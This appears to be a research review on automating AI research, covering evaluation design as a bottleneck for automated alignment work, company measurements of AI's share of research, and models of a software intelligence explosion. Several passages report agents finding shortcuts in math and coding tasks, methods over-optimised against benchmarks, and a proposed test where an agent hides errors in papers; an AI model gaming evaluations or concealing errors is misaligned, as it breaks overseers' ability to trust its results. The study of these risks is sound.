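### Designing evaluations as the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. They are claiming both that ideas are no longer scarce and that evaluations are scarce.

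The evidence on the role of research ideas is mixed. Anthropic suggests that running many experiments that use few resources might compensate for poor research judgment. In August, 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 runs without one. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, because the agents soon converged on similar methods.

In April, however, agents without varied starting directions quickly settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human result, compared with more than four times for agents that had them. The August agents used a newer model and had a literature survey, which may have made human suggestions less useful.

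That survey was a source of human ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods built on a published technique by having the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a single test run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%. The agents were good at refining published work, but they might have much less to build on in a field with little useful literature.

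Many attempts can replace judgment only when each attempt is quick. Five agents could test about 150 methods in two days because each training run took half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that some serious failures will appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each test took two days, the five agents could test only five methods in that time. Choosing well would then matter much more, and in TASTE, models chose between research proposals little better than chance. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which experiments will succeed, so that agents can save the long tests for the most promising ideas.

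The evidence that evaluations are scarce is stronger. Before accepting a benchmark for the August study, researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to check that it measured the intended behaviour. In April, they had to run the search on chat data because the agents found too many shortcuts in the mathematics and coding tasks. People did this work before the agents could start, and it doesn't appear in the agents' hours or costs.

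*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) studied how well agents create benchmarks. People were still central to the work, especially in coming up with benchmark ideas, and the agents were not good enough at finding exploits. METR similarly found that none of the evaluations designed by the models it tested were useful to its staff.

A bottleneck of this kind would limit how much agents can speed up the field. Suppose designing evaluations takes a share e of the time in a typical project, and AI makes everything else k times as fast. The project as a whole speeds up by a factor of:

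1 / (e + (1 − e)/k)

If evaluation design takes 25% of a project's original time and agents do the rest 30 times as fast, the project finishes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could make it only four times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require evaluation design to take less than 10% of the original time, or AI to help with that as well. Safety research could therefore lag behind capabilities research, as the forecast predicts, even if agents became excellent at everything except designing evaluations.

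Handing evaluation design to AI would remove this limit, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-designed metrics to contain flaws that people find harder to spot. If researchers used such a metric in many projects, they would build the same flaw into all of them.

### What the scores may miss in stronger models

Calculating PGR requires correct labels, which Wen and colleagues hid from the agents but kept on the scoring server. In the situation PGR is meant to represent, where a model knows more than any person, nobody would have the correct answers to the hardest questions, so nobody could calculate the model's PGR on them. Developers would have to trust that a method that worked on weaker models would carry over. In the Sonnet 4 trial the method didn't carry over, and the researchers could tell only because they still had a reliable test.

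The August benchmarks may also stop being useful once agents have optimised against them for long enough. Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from different parts of the rankings, on a scale where lower ratings are safer. For deception, the untrained model was rated 7.5. A mid-ranked method lowered the rating to 5.4 and the winning method lowered it to 5.7, so the winner's extra gain on the benchmarks brought no visible improvement in the audit. For prompt injection, the mid-ranked method lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1.

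This is what would happen if the benchmarks were good for identifying poor methods but bad for choosing between good ones. However, the researchers audited only four methods for each of two failures. The ratings could also have levelled off because small models can't become much safer with half an hour of training.

*Alignment is not solved*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, responds to the broader worry by arguing that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Because the model would work at a human level, experts could still read and understand its research. Several areas of alignment already have automatic measures, including PGR and audits like Petri, and the essay predicts that researchers will create more by writing rubrics and revising them until they are hard to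 game. In Anthropic's audits, its models became much better behaved during 2025, often after fairly simple changes to their training.

The essay is less optimistic about tasks without clear criteria. Anthropic's team spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks of this kind and made little progress. The essay warns that once people can no longer understand what a model is doing, alignment work will be like trying to raise the score on a test that researchers can't see and don't fully trust.

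Bowkis and colleagues doubt that reading the research would be enough even at a human level, since the remaining errors would be the ones readers tend to miss. The two sides therefore disagree about how often experts catch serious errors in AI-written alignment research, which researchers can measure. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. The first team would know where the errors were, so the experiment would have a reliable score. If the second team missed many errors, expert approval would be a poor reason to trust an automated alignment researcher.

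## Ratings, interviews and measurements from AI companies

The forecast is about ordinary practice at leading AI companies, which outside tests and one-off experiments can only approximate. The companies' own reports cover that practice directly and broadly fit the predicted order. AI writes most of the code and carries out well-defined tasks, while people set priorities and judge results. But the companies rarely report on kernel, architecture and alignment work separately, so it is hard to tell which of the three is most automated.

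### What researchers expected in 2024

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities how AI might automate their work. All eight expected engineering, such as writing and debugging code, to drive automation over the next five years. Two also thought generating or selecting data was a promising target.

The interviewees' reasons concerned time as much as ease of checking. They described planning and choosing hypotheses as vital but fairly quick, while engineering took up much of a project, even for senior researchers. A tool that speeds up coding would therefore save them more hours than one that suggests ideas, regardless of which task AI learns to do first. Engineering is also easier to check, so the interviews can't show whether the time saved or the ease of checking matters more.

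The researchers disagreed mostly about pace. Two expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of their work. Two expected only a modest effect on research, and the other four fell in between. One researcher called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. By 2026, agents were doing much of what the two optimists had predicted for 2029.

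Owen also showed them sample tasks, such as replacing one component of a model with a more efficient version and then retraining it. One researcher thought an AI that could do this would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save hours or days in a project lasting several months. Six of the eight doubted that AI would reach this level soon.

Several of the obstacles they named involved the difficulty of checking work. One researcher imagined asking an agent to test an architecture from a published paper and hearing that it had failed. The researcher couldn't tell from the failure alone whether the architecture was bad or the agent had written faulty code. Another pointed out that a bug is much harder to find when the program gives wrong results without an error message.

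One answer fits the forecast less well. A researcher thought AI was far from being able to design good code for NVIDIA's chips, which is kernel work, but automated search has since produced kernels that Meta uses in production. However, the researcher was describing how to find a general way of programming the chips that suits both the hardware and the people writing models. That can't be scored with a timer, so even kernel engineering includes some tasks that require judgment.

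### Epoch AI's task ratings

In June 2026, Epoch AI published a list of over sixty tasks that make up AI research. It modelled the list on O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. O\*NET's own entries are too broad to track AI research. The tasks fall into six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, "Run", covers monitoring training runs, keeping large groups of chips working, and keeping models available to users.

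Epoch AI rated each task by how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | Level | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps occasionally, for instance with looking things up |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Leads | Does most of the task from a general request, with a person supervising |
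| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The ratings are the authors' own estimates, which they call quite subjective. This is a particular problem for testing the forecast, because someone who already believes that checkable tasks automate first may rate infrastructure work higher than choosing experiments. The ratings would then repeat the forecast without testing it.

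The list's divisions are more useful. The authors split any task whose parts AI might plausibly automate at very different times. They made especially fine divisions for work that involves research taste, such as deciding whether to try a training recipe at larger scale. They did not organise the list by stage of training, partly because tasks such as writing experiment code would appear under every stage. The list therefore suits a comparison between choosing and running experiments better than one between architecture and alignment research.

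### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic applied the same scale to its own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their AI research is done by AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating.

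By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and none was autonomous.

The 90% figure limits how far any large field could lag at the "collaborates" level. If architecture research made up 20% of the work, AI would be collaborating on at least half of it, even if all the work below that level were in architecture research. Smaller fields could lag much further. If the judgment tasks in alignment research made up only 5% of the work, AI might not be collaborating on any of them.

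The 26% figure is harder to interpret, because the same total could come from kernels and test-writing or from an even mix of all kinds of work. But if AI went from leading almost none of the work to leading a quarter of it in six months, the steps in the forecast could be only months apart.

The method has two weaknesses. Claude rated its own role, and the separate rating model may overlook the same things. The sample also came from written records, but a researcher may decide what to try next in a conversation or while thinking alone. Judgment tasks may therefore be underrepresented, which would make the company look more automated than it is. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to verify such measurements.

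### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also published in September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system.

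The forecast predicts this division of labour, but AI's ability may not be the only reason for it. A company might keep people in charge of scaling decisions even if AI made them well, because mistakes are expensive and someone has to be accountable. Records of who does the work don't show which of these reasons apply.

OpenAI has also published success rates for different kinds of work. According to Udinmwen, by November OpenAI's agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

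Without human completion times for the tasks, these figures can't count for or against the forecast. They appear to count against it because inference code can usually be tested and timed, much like a kernel, while someone checking a training run may have to interpret ambiguous signs of trouble. But the tasks may also differ greatly in length. With b = 1 in METR's formula for time horizons, a model that succeeds at 79% of one set of tasks would succeed at 25% of tasks about 11 times as long, even if both sets were equally easy to check. A complex coding project could easily take 11 times as long as a routine check.

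### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for over 11 weeks, until late October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, although companies give it free use of their models. One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

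METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

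METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the speed of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8 and other causes 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of the other causes, but thinks some factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version.

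The finding most relevant to the forecast is that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". In its summary of the study, Globaia attributes the acceleration mainly to AI helping researchers. Progress may therefore have doubled while people still led the most important work. This fits the forecast if that work is also the hardest to check, but it may simply be the work Anthropic is least willing to hand over.

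METR also saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, and no strong diminishing returns, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. If AI speeds up only checkable tasks, judgment tasks should eventually limit overall progress, so the lack of a visible bottleneck could mean that AI is speeding up judgment too. But if judgment took only 10% of the original research time, the company could work several times as fast without speeding up judgment, so a doubling may be too small to reveal the limit.

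### What the redactions and totals hide

METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence and said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and several other key measures.

Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of its access, which included separate data on pretraining and reinforcement learning that might have helped to test the forecast. The public version has no estimates of acceleration, or of AI's share in it, for either stage. Such estimates would be more useful than a single figure for the whole company, although they would not separate kernel work from architecture research, since both can improve pretraining.

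The same overall speedup can come from different changes in each area of research. Suppose efficiency work, architecture research and data work each produced a third of Anthropic's earlier progress. Overall progress would double if all three sped up twofold, or if efficiency work sped up fourfold and the other two didn't change, since (4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2. METR would measure the same acceleration in both cases, but the forecast would look wrong in the first and right in the second.

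METR's estimate of progress is similarly limited, because it covers only Anthropic's models' benchmark performance on well-specified tasks. The models' judgment could be improving much more slowly without lowering the estimate. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, so the latest models may have improved more than their scores show.

This evidence covers almost no alignment research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway. Compute would have been a poor guide to automation anyway, since Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models does.

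### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's risk report also concentrates on overall speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its production software, and that AI made the company's research significantly faster. The public version of the report put the speed-up below a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, but that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

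METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, though it may matter for a company's safety commitments. It is irrelevant to the order in which research tasks automate.

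The share of code that Claude writes is a more specific measure, and it shows that AI does a lot of one important, fairly checkable kind of work. But production code ranges from kernels to internal websites, and experiments in architecture and alignment research also need code. Claude could write nearly all the code for an alignment project while a person chose the question and interpreted the results.

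### Self-reported gains

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. In an earlier Anthropic survey, employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They used it most often to fix errors and understand existing code. They spent slightly less time on each kind of task but produced considerably more.

Later estimates were much higher. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain with its Mythos model, and Cotra mentions informal staff estimates of about twelvefold with newer internal models. These figures don't form a reliable trend, because people may not have been answering the same question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI if its technical staff could do everything four times as fast, including meetings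 and thinking. According to the essay, a gain of that size is very unlikely for Mythos.

When it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options.

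Self-reports probably understate AI's help with judgment, which would make checkable tasks seem further ahead than they are. An engineer can easily notice that Claude fixed a bug in ten minutes instead of two hours, but it is much harder to notice that a suggestion from Claude led to a better experiment, since nobody knows how the alternative would have gone.

Counting code avoids the need to ask people, but the amount of code is an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day as they had before coding agents, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from the same figure that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa assumed that new code is as good and as concise as old code,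 and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Models can therefore improve very quickly even when the request is vague, which is evidence against a large gap in the rate of improvement. However, developers train models heavily on code, and whoever judged the attempts may have relied partly on tests.

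### Task-level records that would settle the order

Anthropic already has much of the data needed for a proper test. The next step would be to have people rate the evaluator for each of its 378 categories without seeing how far AI has automated that category.

Suppose 40% of the categories were judged checkable, and all the categories were the same size. AI would lead about 98 of the 378 categories. If evaluators made no difference, about 39 of those 98 would be checkable, and chance alone would rarely raise the number above 48. The forecast predicts a much higher number. If the count were near 39, evaluator availability would be a poor predictor of which categories AI leads at Anthropic.

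This would test the effect of evaluators at one date. Finding the order in which tasks automated would require the month in which each category reached each level of automation. The categories would have to stay the same from month to month. Otherwise a task could drop out of the records once AI made it trivial, and the records would understate how much work had been automated. Alignment tasks with a benchmark would need to be separate from those that depend on expert judgment.

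The records should also include how long each task takes a skilled person, which would resolve the problem with OpenAI's two success rates. They should also show how much was spent on training environments for each kind of task, which would help separate the effect of evaluators from that of investment. Recording who chose the task, who approved the result and how often someone had to redo the work would show whether AI led the work or only produced the first draft. Outside experts could rate a sample of the tasks to check Claude's ratings.

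Companies could publish the percentage of checkable tasks that AI leads, and the same percentage for judgment tasks, without giving away much to competitors. These figures would reveal far less about how a company trains its models than the measurements Anthropic removed from METR's study.

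## What the order implies for acceleration through software alone

If companies published those percentages, forecasters could estimate how much AI might speed up research before judgment tasks began to limit the speedup. Companies also keep buying chips, which speeds up progress whether or not AI does any research. To separate the two effects, forecasters often study software-only acceleration, which is faster AI progress from better algorithms and code on a fixed stock of hardware.

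Software could raise the pace of progress once, or each improvement could bring the next one sooner, so that the pace keeps rising. The second case is the "explosion" in the title of Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If AI took over only the checkable tasks, a single rise would be much more likely than an explosion.

### The bottleneck formula

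Just as evaluation design could limit how much AI speeds up alignment research, any work that AI can't speed up limits research as a whole. If a share s of the necessary work becomes instant and the rest is unchanged, research speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − s)

That gives a speed-up of 1.4 when s is 30%, 2 when it is 50% and 10 when it is 90%. The last few tasks matter most, since going from 90% to 95% would double the speed-up from 10 to 20. The share s measures time rather than the number of tasks, and it includes only time that delays the project. If an engineer writes code while waiting for an experiment, making the coding instant would not finish the project sooner.

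Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, thinks that easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas make up fairly little of today's AI research. The clearest examples include building internal research tools and experimenting with prompts or agent software where there is a good benchmark that is cheap to run. He expects that if AI excelled only at these tasks, AI companies would speed up moderately until other work held them back. That would be consistent with these tasks making up 30% to 50% of the research.

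Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's model-development work in August. If that work had taken 26% of research time and Claude did it instantly, the formula would give a speedup of only 1.35 times. METR estimated that the pace of progress at the company had roughly doubled, so AI must have sped up other work too, unless much of the acceleration had a different cause. Claude led or collaborated on over 90% of the work, and the formula leaves out any help with tasks that people still lead.

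### When researchers change what they do

The formula also assumes that research needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, but researchers can shift toward work that AI does quickly. A team that needs a month to implement each new design has to choose carefully among ten of them. If AI can implement all ten overnight, the team can test a small version of each and needs less judgment to find a good one. Greenblatt adds that companies could use architectures that are now too complicated to be worth implementing.

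*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI that can't do research on its own. Such AI could still turn instructions into code, run experiments, look for bugs and flag results that look wrong. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and companies can collect plenty of scored examples of them to train on. Researchers would then learn sooner which of their ideas worked.

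Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this kind of shift. The number σ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. As σ approaches zero, tasks are needed in fixed proportions. If AI can do a share s of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, the greatest possible speed-up is:

(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ))

At σ = 0, this is the bottleneck formula. Tadepalli's calibration uses σ = 0.61, which raises the ceiling a great deal. The last column of the table uses the same model but caps AI labour at ten times the human researchers' labour.

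| Share of tasks AI can do | Fixed proportions | σ = 0.61, unlimited AI labour | σ = 0.61, ten times human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 10 | About 370 | 11 |

When AI can do half the tasks, being able to shift work more than doubles the speed-up, even with limited AI labour. When it can do 90%, the shortage of AI labour becomes the main limit. With fixed hardware, a company can get more AI labour only by running its models more efficiently.

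### Faster code on the same chips

Kernel, compiler and scheduling work makes better use of existing chips, but a chip can carry out only so many operations per second. If a program uses a share u of that peak, faster code can speed it up by at most a factor of 1/u. A program running at 40% of the peak can therefore become at most 2.5 times as fast. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only about 1%.

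Engineers can get past this ceiling by changing the computation, such as by using an algorithm that needs fewer operations or lower-precision arithmetic, which many chips can do faster. But these changes are often harder to check, so the fixed ceiling applies to the efficiency work that has the best evaluator.

Algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). That averages about 2.5-fold a year. Bringing a program from 40% to 100% of a chip's peak is also a 2.5-fold gain, so it would equal about one year of this progress.

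Faster code has a further benefit, because it makes experiments cheaper and lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. They may then find more improvements. Suppose every gain leads to another one half as large. A first gain of 10% would lead to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, for a total of about 20%. If each gain is r times as large as the one before, the total is the first gain multiplied by:

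1 / (1 − r)

If each gain is r times the previous one, the total at r = 0.9 is ten times the first gain, and at r = 1 or above the gains never shrink. Kernel improvements alone, however, can't exceed the chip's peak performance, so any long-running loop depends on better algorithms.

Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how fast progress would be if AI took over all AI research but no intelligence explosion followed. Davidson's quick best guesses put software progress at 3.3 times today's pace. If software accounts for half of AI progress and computing power keeps growing as before, overall AI progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. Automating only the checkable tasks would presumably speed up progress less.

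### From better AI to more research labour

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Total effort also includes computing power for experiments, so it can grow more slowly than labour.

The strengths of the stages multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% gain at the start of each stage produces gains of 2%, 0.5% and 0.8%, respectively. A full turn of the loop then multiplies a gain by 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and over repeated turns the total reaches five times the first gain. If AI could help only with checkable tasks and the first number fell from 2 to 1, a full turn would multiply a gain by 0.4, and the total would be only about 1.7 times the first gain.

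After METR's study of Anthropic, Davidson raised his estimate of the first stage the most, because a moderate increase in capability seemed to have produced a large increase in research labour. Cunningham and colleagues measured this stage with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point makes research 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4.0 times at 15%.

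The 9% figure comes from self-reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it has the usual problems of such data. It also seems to be rising. But it mostly reflects coding, and Cunningham and colleagues note that AI could become very good at particular kinds of optimisation without becoming as good at finding other algorithmic improvements. The loop would then weaken once AI had taken over most of the optimisation work, even if the figure had passed 15% by then.

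In Tadepalli's model, a software intelligence explosion requires AI both to learn more kinds of research task and to do the same tasks with less computing power. Either change increases AI labour, but neither is enough alone. If AI only gets more efficient, the tasks that people still do eventually limit progress, so automation has to keep spreading. But if AI only learns more tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work.

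For each of the two, Tadepalli estimates a return, which has to be above 1 for an explosion.

| | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI learns to do more tasks | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| AI does tasks with less computing power | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

An explosion happened in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them, and published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten.

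The forecast about evaluators mainly affects the first row. Tadepalli estimated how fast AI learns new tasks from METR's time horizons, which come largely from software tasks with good evaluators. If AI is learning judgment tasks half as fast, the return would be about 1.7, still well above 1. It would fall below 1 if AI were learning them about three and a half times as slowly. If AI learned only the checkable tasks, no explosion could happen in this model, however efficient AI became.

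### From more labour to more research effort

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to test whether extra labour can make up for a lack of computing power. In their baseline model, it can. But when they accounted for the growing size of leading models, they found that labour and computing power are complements, so a shortage of either holds research back.

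The disagreement is over how large experiments have to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, AI can get more out of the same chips by finding better experiments to run. If experiments have to grow with the largest models, a company with a fixed supply of chips can run fewer and fewer of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from the limited data that an explosion would not be possible in the second case, and that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way.

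In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland argue against a strict limit. They compare today's AI companies with an imaginary one that has the same total computing power but fewer researchers and much less time. Most people would expect the imaginary company to make substantially less progress. If so, labour and time matter, and a company with a huge number of very fast AI researchers should make substantially more progress than today's companies do.

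The comparison shows that chips are not the only limit on today's companies. But with a fixed supply of chips, halving a company's research staff could slow progress much more than doubling it would speed progress up. How much extra labour helps depends on how close companies already are to running every experiment worth running.

Greenblatt has used an equation that lies between the two extremes. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains, it makes software progress proportional to:

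labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With research compute fixed, ten times as much labour makes software progress about 3.5 times as fast. Cotra works backwards through a similar calculation to estimate how much AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers. If training compute supplies half of overall progress and has not sped up, the pace of software progress has to triple for the overall pace to double. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. Since the easiest improvements are made first, the multiple needed by now might be ten.

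Those are very large numbers for AI that helps mainly with checkable tasks. Under the bottleneck formula, researchers would work four times as fast only if AI did 75% of their work instantly, and nine times as fast only if it did 89%. But with σ = 0.61 and unlimited AI labour, 42% and 58% would be enough. So even if Cotra's range is right, it doesn't show that AI has taken over judgment tasks. Researchers may instead have learned to do more of their work in ways that AI can help with.

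They may also have had more chips. Davidson argues that the doubling at Anthropic is evidence against a strict computing limit because labour sped up and growth in computing power didn't. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubling, but Tadepalli points to the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Counting those chips lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to below 50%. If that is right, the doubling is weak evidence of what extra labour could do with fixed hardware. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how its research compute has grown.

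### From more effort to better AI

Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists measure this with another return, also called r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and chips are no obstacle. Each doubling of software efficiency then doubles the AI workforce but needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last doubling. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of:

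2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months and r is 1.5, the next two take 4.8 and 3.8 months, and progress keeps speeding up. If r is 0.75, they take 7.6 and 9.5 months, and progress slows. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI research, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 and all favour an explosion.

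These estimates could be too high, because they come from years when training runs were growing, and some algorithms help much more in large models than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a 2025 paper that compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older architecture. To reach the same loss, the Transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's computation in very small training runs, and about a twenty-eighth in runs 100 times larger. The paper projects that all algorithmic improvements together made pretraining 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, but would have made it only 155 times as efficient if training runs had stayed at a fixed, fairly small size. At that fixed size, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7.

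If the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 needed the same correction, they would fall to about 0.6 to 1.0, and an explosion would be unlikely. Davidson argues that the correction should be much smaller, because AI companies probably compare each new model with the algorithms of a few months or a year before, when training runs were only a few times smaller. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with three times as much computation as the year before and finds that its new algorithms are 3.3 times as efficient, but only 2.5 times when tested at the previous year's size. That would lower the estimates of r by about a quarter, to between 0.9 and 1.4, which would make an explosion possible but far from certain.

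Forethought also gives a reason to expect faster progress than in the past. Each increase in the size of training runs may make a new set of algorithms worth using, and researchers have had little time to explore the ones that suit today's largest models. But AI that excels only at checkable tasks could miss these algorithms, because their benefit hardly appears in small trials.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) combines these stages. It assumes that AI has taken over all AI research and that computing power for experiments stays constant. Its summary gives about a 60% chance that software alone would then produce more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. So even with full automation, Forethought expected the returns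 to run out fairly soon in most cases.

### Whether checkable tasks could be enough

Greenblatt expects skill at checkable tasks to bring only a moderate speed-up, except in an extreme case. He imagines AI that can do any easily checked task a trillion times faster and more cheaply than a person but is otherwise no better than the models of early 2026. He thinks AI research would then speed up enormously, perhaps through a vast number of small experiments. Search could then replace much of the judgment people use to decide what to try.

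Real AI is nowhere near a trillion times cheaper, and cheap labour doesn't make a large experiment cheap. In the earlier example, $167,000 paid for ten training runs of a model with 10 billion parameters, and it would still pay for only ten if AI researchers cost nothing. Greenblatt says AI would need research judgment at least as good as that of the best human experts to make better use of those runs than they could. In early 2026 he thought that was several years away.

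AI's speed would probably be useful even if its judgment were well short of the best human level. Greenblatt thinks much current progress comes from fairly routine research, so even engineers with mediocre judgment could speed it up a lot if they worked fast enough. With somewhat better judgment, AI could do months of such work alone while people supplied the ideas.

### Forecasts of full automation in 2027

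The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to meet this standard soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

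The group's forecast had changed quickly. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model, partly because it predicted a smaller speedup in research from AI before then. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts only slightly earlier. Then METR published its study of Anthropic, from which the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November.

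The group used several methods to forecast the date of a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how far AI has automated its work | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
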